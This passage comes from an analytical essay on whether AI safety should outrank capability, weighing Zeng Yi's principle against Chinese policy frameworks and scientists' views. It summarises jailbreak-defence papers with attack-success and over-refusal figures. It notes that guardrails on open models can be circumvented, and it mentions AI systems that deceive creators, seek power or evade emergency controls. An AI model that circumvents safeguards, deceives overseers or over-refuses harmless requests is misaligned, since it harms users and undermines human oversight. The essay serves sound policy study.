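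Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, looked for the part of a model's internal state that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They recorded the state for both kinds of request and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the direction in which the states varied most. When a new request arrives, the defence pushes the model's state along this "safety direction":

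h′ = h + α(d ⊙ m)

Here h is the original state, d the safety direction and α the strength of the push. The mask m keeps the largest components of d and sets the rest to zero, so the defence changes about 5% of the state.

The team tried this on nine models with 100 harmful requests and ten kinds of jailbreak. For Llama-3-70B, the share of attacks that failed rose from 61.4% to 100%. The team measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests on which a score of 50 means the defended model does as well as the original. Llama-3-70B scored 53.5, so it lost no usefulness. Gemma-2-9B lost a little, scoring 47.4, while its share of failed attacks rose from 54.5% to 78.1%.

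The other seven models all scored above 50. But the published results for two of them, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B, are identical in almost every column, which looks like a copying mistake. The paper also describes an "inherent trade-off", because a stronger push makes the model safer but eventually less useful. The team did find a setting at which most models lost almost no usefulness.

The newer defence intervenes only when it detects danger. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, trained a small model as a safety expert and ran it beside a larger one. At each word, the defence compares the two models' predictions. An artificial neuron adds up the disagreement over time, and when the total crosses a threshold, the defence moves the larger model's probabilities towards the expert's:

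p = p_b + α(p_e − p_b)

The larger model's probability for a word is p_b and the expert's is p_e. Before it answers, the larger model rates the request's risk, which sets α to 0.9 for a risky request and 0.1 for any other.

The defence cut the success rate of attacks on Vicuna, a weakly protected model, from between 67% and 96%, depending on the type of attack, to less than 9%. The table shows the defence's effect on harmless work, with the score before the defence first.

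| Test | Vicuna | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems solved | 21.5% → 17.8% | 81.5% → 78.8% | 93.2% → 93.3% |
| Useful answers to harmless requests that look harmful | 79.2% → 65.0% | 22.0% → 16.5% | 60.0% → 45.1% |

The maths result for Qwen3 matches what Zeng described in Wuzhen. Llama 3.1's maths performance fell a little and Vicuna's fell rather more. But all three models gave fewer useful answers to harmless requests that looked dangerous, and Qwen3 gave a quarter fewer. Someone who asks how to kill a process on a computer and gets a refusal is worse off, even if the model is as good at maths as before. Shen, Lv and colleagues report a "small but measurable utility difference" for Qwen3.

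Other researchers have had better results with harmless requests. *AISA* (2026) describes a defence of the same name that kept harmfulness scores below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 in every test, while the model performed nearly the same on harmless prompts as it did without the defence. Defending a model against jailbreaks therefore doesn't have to make it refuse too much.

Conversely, making a model more capable can make it less safe. Tong and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, and found Speciale more vulnerable on several measures. They read this as support for a "performance-safety trade-off", and wrote that the pursuit of extreme reasoning often "inevitably" encroaches on safety. Zeng was a corresponding author of that paper nine months before he told Xing that there was no real loss.

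One pair of models cannot show that anything is inevitable. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, which it attributes to their ability to reflect before answering. It also found that later training can reduce safety, and concludes that developers should treat safety as an explicit constraint or a core objective at that stage. On this view, Zeng's two statements may be compatible, because training only for reasoning may reduce safety, but a developer who works on safety throughout can keep both reasoning and safety.

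Safeguards in commercial products have a drawback that laboratory tests miss. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as the company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The stronger model kept its capabilities, but people could not use it for those requests. Safety work also takes time and computing power, and Zeng himself asks developers to slow down.

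All these experiments tested ordinary language models, mostly on whether they refuse harmful requests. They show very little about what it would take to give a superintelligence good goals, since nobody knows how to do that.

Using this premise to support the principle also raises a logical difficulty. If safety never reduced capability, a developer who cared only about capability would have no reason to lower the guardrails, and Zeng would not need to forbid it. The principle constrains a developer only where safety does reduce capability. The Wuzhen claim is useful for persuading companies that they will lose little by following the principle, but it gives them no reason to follow it when they would lose a lot.

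### Making superintelligence safe for everyone requires cooperation

Zeng grants that one country or company might build the first superintelligence without help, but he argues that making it safe for all of humanity requires global cooperation. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made a similar point to the Security Council in September 2026. Bengio, as quoted by He Tao, said that no country can contain the risk alone.

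The obvious difficulty is that a company that slows down alone may lose the race. Suppose two companies are competing and only the winner's system could cause a catastrophe, with a 1% chance if the winner was careful and a 10% chance if it hurried. If both hurry, the risk is 10%. If one slows down and is then certain to lose, the risk is still 10%, so that company has given up its position without reducing the risk. If both slow down, the risk falls to 1%.

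These numbers are only an illustration, but they also show where the objection is weak. The race is an argument against a company acting alone to take precautions that would slow it down a lot. A careful company that still had an even chance of winning would reduce the risk to 5.5%, and if Zeng is right about what safeguards require, many of them would hardly slow it down.

Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, observes that experts around the world recognise the risks of AI and call for cooperation, but states compete as fiercely as before. Dong suspects that countries and companies now also compete over how to define AI risk, each promoting the definition that suits them. Dong is fairly hopeful about this and regards it as a necessary stage of learning.

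Zeng calls for an efficient and effective international institution to coordinate AI governance. He welcomes the scientific panel and the global dialogue that the UN General Assembly decided to set up in August 2025, and wants countries to go further. He says those with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. In Wuzhen he also proposed, more modestly, that countries notify one another of serious safety incidents so that each does not have to repeat the same failure and invent its own guardrail.

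Even this would require institutions that most countries lack. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, using information up to the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also wants countries to coordinate verification, so that outsiders can check whether a developer has kept its promises. Verification is essential in a race, because a company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have done the same.

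Some of the competitors now say they want limits too. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. They would raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. This resembles the threshold reading of Zeng's principle, except that the limit applies to capability and not directly to risk.

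OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), with his company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Laboratories that had to stay under the limit might use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity score.

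The proposal partly answers the race objection, since it shows that a leading company would accept limits if others did. But it is still only a proposal, and a deal among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Zeng's international body would have to extend the limits to them, and he has not explained how it would make a government or company comply.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

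Zeng's conclusion depends mainly on the claims that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could cause an irreversible catastrophe and that nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent it. The difference between superintelligence and earlier tools matters because the problem couldn't be fixed afterwards, but the first claim already implies this by describing the catastrophe as irreversible.

His argument also depends on an unstated value judgement that no gain in capability is worth this kind of risk. Someone could accept all the evidence about deception and break-ins and still think a superintelligence able to cure most diseases would justify a small chance of disaster.

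The conclusion does not depend on safety taking little time or money. It does not strictly depend on global cooperation either, because a developer can have a duty that its rivals ignore. But if slowing down alone would only let a more reckless developer win the race, following the principle could not protect anyone until the others had agreed to follow it too.

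## How the principle compares with other Chinese positions

Zeng would have to persuade China's own government and companies to follow the principle, as well as foreign ones. Officials and leading researchers in China agree with him that AI must be safe, but most disagree with him about what should happen when safety gets in the way of development.

### Coordinating development and security

The government's formula is 统筹发展和安全, "coordinating development and security", which means pursuing both aims together. Five months after the Zeng interview, *People's Daily* repeated it in *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), roughly "high-level security to escort the high-quality development of AI". In that wording, security protects development but does not decide whether it should go ahead. 安全 also has a wider meaning here than in most of what Zeng says. The article presents AI as a key variable in national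 security, whereas Zeng worries mainly about a system that people cannot control.

The government has economic reasons for refusing to put safety first. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the government's growing emphasis on AI innovation to the wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. Meng Yaxu (2026) writes in *“我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展，要学会既‘踩油门’又‘踩刹车’”* that AI and related industries should be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of the current five-year plan.

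Meng's headline quotes Chen Gang, the Communist Party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region that hopes to adapt AI from China's big cities for Southeast Asian markets. In September 2026 Chen told a meeting of Chinese and Southeast Asian ministers that risk is no reason to give up on AI, and that people must learn to use both the accelerator and the brake. The meeting included the first point in its consensus. Braking is a response to a danger that has appeared, while Zeng's principle is more about how to build AI in the first place.

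Two days earlier, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve the measures against losing control of it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently called for slower progress in AI capabilities, but Guo does not ask anyone to slow down in the remarks Meng quotes.

### How a bottom line differs from a first principle

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, had set out the government's view in more detail at the UN Security Council meeting that Zeng briefed in July 2023. According to the UN record, Zhang began with "putting ethics first", meaning that rules for AI should start from human welfare. He then called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld". He wanted people to test AI throughout its life cycle and to be able to press "the pause button at critical moments". Near the end, he promised that China would "continue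 to prioritize development".

Ethics, safety and development can't all come first in the same sense. In his promise about development, Zhang was probably talking about the development of countries, not telling companies to put capability before safety. He made the promise just after mentioning Xi Jinping's three global initiatives, on development, security and civilisation, and then turned to common security and cultural exchange, so he was probably applying the three initiatives to AI in turn. He had also complained that some developed countries obstruct the technological progress of others.

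A bottom line is a limit that nobody may cross, but people may pursue other aims within it. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run a power grid, and the bottom line is that human operators must always be able to stop it. The company may give the agent control of every switch if tests show the operators can stop it. If the agent is safer than the limit requires, the company may remove some checks to make it faster.

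A company that followed Zeng would first ask whether the agent needed to control the switches. Later, it could not remove the checks just to gain speed, even if the agent stayed within the limit. Zhang's bottom line works like a threshold rule, and Zeng also forbids trading protection for capability.

Zhang's pause button also requires that people can still stop the system. That was a reasonable assumption for the AI of 2023, but Zeng's case for the principle depends on the possibility that people could not stop a superintelligence.

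### What the official rules require

The most detailed official guidance is the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. One of its principles is to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and the next makes preventing risk "the starting point and ultimate goal". The second sounds much like Zeng's first principle and was published 16 months before the interview, but it is a starting point for governing AI rather than developing it. The same list also gives "equal emphasis" to development and security, and none of the principles specifies which a developer should put first when the two conflict.

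Some of TC260's practical measures are closer to what Zeng wants. The committee asks developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data, so that safety work starts before the model is trained. It also asks for AI systems to be registered, and protected from design to maintenance, if their computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold or if companies use them in particular industries.

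TC260 says much less about superintelligence. It names the risk that AI might become self-aware and try to seize control from humans, but puts it last, among the "ethical risks". The technical measures against these risks are filtering data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination, and emergency controls for AI in sensitive sectors. Emergency controls would help with a system that malfunctions, but much less with one that was trying to get around them.

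TC260 has updated its AI Safety Governance Framework every September. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the main changes in 2025 as a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

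Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The new version still gives development and safety equal weight and matches its measures to the level of risk, according to CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Under the framework, companies should build safety requirements into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal. They should also assess themselves, with third parties verifying the results and regulators making further checks.

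Comments from two officials quoted by CCTV News show how far Chinese AI regulation is from Zeng's principle. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies praised regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under supervision, because they leave room to make and correct mistakes. That approach can work for a faulty chatbot, but Zeng argues that people may not get the chance to correct a mistake with a superintelligence. Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the internet regulator, said that regular professional testing of guardrails was still missing and urgently needed. Without it, a regulator cannot easily tell whether a company has weakened its guardrails.

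The framework is also advisory. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a note by the American law firm Haynes Boone, calls the first version "non-binding", and Meng says the third makes recommendations.

China has binding rules for AI. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues name the 2023 interim measures for generative AI services and the 2025 measures for labelling AI-generated content. According to Singer and colleagues, the 2023 measures require providers to evaluate safety, but these evaluations focus mainly on politically sensitive content. The government also softened the 2023 measures between the draft and the final version, which calls for equal emphasis on development and safety. The labels required by the 2025 measures help people recognise what AI has produced. Neither set of rules is designed to test whether a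 model would deceive its developer or resist being shut down.

### Gong Ke and the danger of not developing

Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on China's AI development strategy, rejects demands for absolute safety and thinks it is more dangerous not to develop AI. He told Xu in the October 2026 interview that AI is social as well as technical, and according to the headline, development and safety must form a unity. Gong wants regulators to adapt quickly, developers to monitor models throughout their life, and engineers to build ethical rules into their designs. The last of these is very close to Zeng's "gene".

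Gong's other statements help explain why he might think it dangerous not to develop. In a July speech reported in Lü Qian's *学者论道AI浪潮* (2026), he called AI an advanced productive force and said that worry alone solves nothing. He also described global warming as a fever of the Earth and wanted AI to serve sustainable development. He had written in *绿色智能经济* (2026), an opinion piece for Caixin, that developing AI is not an end in itself and that the goal is for humanity to develop sustainably. On this view, a society that refuses AI gives up a tool for addressing problems that already hurt people.

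Gong's word for the danger of not developing, 不安全 ("insecurity"), could also cover national weakness. TC260 counts foreign export restrictions on chips and software among the safety risks of AI, because they can cut off supplies. If dependence on foreign technology is a danger, then developing faster at home is partly a safety measure, and development and safety conflict less. This argument works only because 安全 means both "safety" and "security", since a country that makes all its own chips can still lose control of an AI system.

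Gong's argument is convincing for AI in general but much weaker for superintelligence. Engineers can use AI to design better solar panels without building a system that surpasses humans in every respect. Gong also said in July that the more powerful AI becomes, the better people have to be at steering it, and he called this the greatest challenge in AI development today. If people do not yet know how to steer a superintelligence, his view is a reason to delay building one.

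Zeng thinks that nobody will ever build a provably safe AI, and he does not demand absolute safety. Several scholars at the July 2026 forum where he spoke considered absolute safety hard to achieve and wanted to reduce risk as far as possible, Zhao, Liu and Kong report.

On 19 September 2026, Caixin's weekly magazine ran a commentary headlined *与其呼吁减速 不如严守AI安全底线* ("Rather than call for a slowdown, strictly guard AI's safety bottom line"), probably in response to calls like Amodei's. There is a good case for this preference, because a limit stops only the developers who exceed it, whereas a slowdown also holds back careful ones. But someone has to be able to measure whether a developer has exceeded the limit, and Wang had just said that China lacked regular tests of guardrails. Extra time would help people develop those tests. Zeng wants both a limit and a slightly slower pace.

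### The AI-45° Law

Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes that AI safety and capability improve at the same rate. Zhou calls this the "AI-45° Law" because progress would follow a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. Despite its name, the law is a recommendation, since Zhou thinks safety work has fallen behind.

The law restrains developers more than the government's formula does, because under the law a developer whose safety work has stalled should stop increasing capability until that work recovers. It also resembles what Zeng said in 2023, when he wanted thinking about safety to move forward with each advance in AI.

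But equal progress does not close an existing gap. If a model scores 60 for capability and 20 for safety, and both rise by 30 points, safety is still 40 points behind. Zhou could reply that safety has to catch up first and then follow the line. A harder problem is that safety and capability have no common unit. If the laboratory doubled the number of points on its safety test, the line would steepen from 45 to about 63 degrees without any model becoming safer.

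Zhou's 45° law and Zeng's principle both forbid developers from weakening guardrails to gain capability. Zhou's law lets developers keep building more powerful systems as long as safety keeps pace, but Zeng's principle also requires them to ask whether the next system is acceptable at all. If greater capability makes the same small error far more harmful, as Zeng believes, an equal improvement in safety may not be enough.

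The newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds Zhou's technical plan rather vague. The plan sorts safety methods into three layers: those that bring a model roughly into line with human values, those that let people intervene in how it works, and the most advanced, which would let it reflect on its own behaviour. According to the essay, the plan puts similar methods in different layers, and some of the "methods" are really research goals.

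Zhou has since moved closer to Zeng, at least in words, by calling for a shift from making AI safe to making safe AI. The essay objects that the training of SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's main example, does not obviously differ from that of other leading models, but it credits the laboratory with some of the best research in China on testing AI for dangerous capabilities.

Two older scientists disagree with Zeng. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 pause letter, as Zeng did. But in 2025 Huang said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, thinks that intelligent machines need some freedom and cannot obey humans completely. Like Zeng, he has suggested that fully aligning a language model with humans would require giving it self-awareness.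 Zeng wants to try something like this, but Zhang thinks it is unnecessary because machine intelligence need not resemble human intelligence.

### The scientists closest to Zeng

Zeng has more in common with the Chinese members of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and foreign scientists agree on joint statements. IDAIS lists Zeng as a signatory of its statements from Oxford in 2023 and from Beijing and Venice in 2024. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, also signed all three. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University policy expert, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

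These scientists share Zeng's fear of extinction. Singer and colleagues quote Yao telling a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In Beijing that year, the scientists proposed a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, or deceive their creators. The ban would apply however useful such a system might be, so it goes further than balancing risks against benefits. The 2025 Shanghai statement, published about six months before Zeng's interview, called for systems that are safe by design from the beginning, which is a large part of what he meant by a gene.

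The London statement of April 2026 deals with more immediate dangers. It warns that within a year, people with very few resources will gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have had. The Institute for AI Industry Research at Tsinghua University published the text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) and named Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the participants. It did not list the signatories, so the account does not show whether Zeng signed.

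The London scientists want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They want a legal agreement because voluntary promises alone are not enough. They consider delay especially important for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. A developer could accept these threshold rules for dangerous capabilities without accepting Zeng's view of how to design a superintelligence.

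Several of the same people helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as notable figures in its creation. The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy and the Shanghai laboratory.

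Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to emphasise safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home.

The association mainly represents China abroad. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and no role in testing Chinese models. Britain had given its institute £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The association may also lose its diplomatic role. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a new world AI organisation proposed by China is likely to replace it as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

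### Has the principle influenced policy?

Zeng has access to policymakers. He sits on the national committee for AI governance, and *People's Daily* gave the principle a national audience. The World Internet Conference programme behind the report he wrote with Wang and others includes experts from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax and ZTE among its members and contributors. But in that report, Zeng and colleagues describe the Chinese position as "balanced development and safety".

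Version 3.0 of the safety framework is the best available test of whether officials adopted Zeng's ranking, because TC260 published it eight months after the interview. Officials could have put safety first there, but they kept giving safety and development equal weight. The instruction to build safety into every stage matches Zeng's position, but it is poor evidence of his influence, since TC260 had already asked for protection throughout the life cycle in 2024.

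Chinese leaders seem to take the danger of AI more seriously than they once did. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, held a study session on AI whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the association's founders may be influencing the leadership. Zeng could have contributed to this change, but warning about risks is different from ranking safety above development.

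Seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have also signed safety commitments from an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. At Wuzhen in November 2026, Fang Rong, chairwoman of the telecoms company ZTE, said that ZTE builds safety governance into the whole life of its products, according to Guangming Online's *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (2026).

At Wuzhen, Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said that colleagues were limiting some capabilities of the company's open-source models to reduce the risks of releasing them. If so, DeepSeek is giving up some capability for safety, which is the choice Zeng wants developers to make. Gao did not say which capabilities they were limiting or by how much, and did not connect the practice with Zeng.

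Open release also conflicts with Zeng's demand that nobody be able to delete a model's safety. Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's Qwen language models, admitted at the same event that a company cannot take back an open model, and that outside developers may get around its guardrails. But Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, argued that only open source can make AI widely available. To provide wide access, these companies accept a risk that the principle, taken literally, would not allow.

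Outside analysts doubt that official concern will change much. Singer and colleagues think the government supports the association mainly because it wants a place in international discussions, and they had not seen this support lead to any domestic requirement for rigorous tests of the most advanced models. Their June 2025 study predates version 3.0, but Wang's complaint about missing tests suggests that the problem remains. Dong, who writes from Tsinghua, makes the related point that China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" both appeals to common interests and challenges Western dominance.

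*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers it plausible that some scientists talk about safety partly to look far-sighted, especially those whose interest is recent or shallow. It doubts that they are putting on a show for foreigners, because they make many of these statements in Chinese to Chinese audiences. Zeng has published research on safety and repeated his warnings for more than three years, so the cynical explanation fits him poorly. Even if he is sincere, we can't infer that anyone in power agrees with him.

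A rule barring companies from releasing a more capable model with weaker guardrails than the last one would be much better evidence of influence. TC260's first framework has no such rule among its principles or technical measures, and neither Xinhuanet nor CCTV News mentions one in the third framework.
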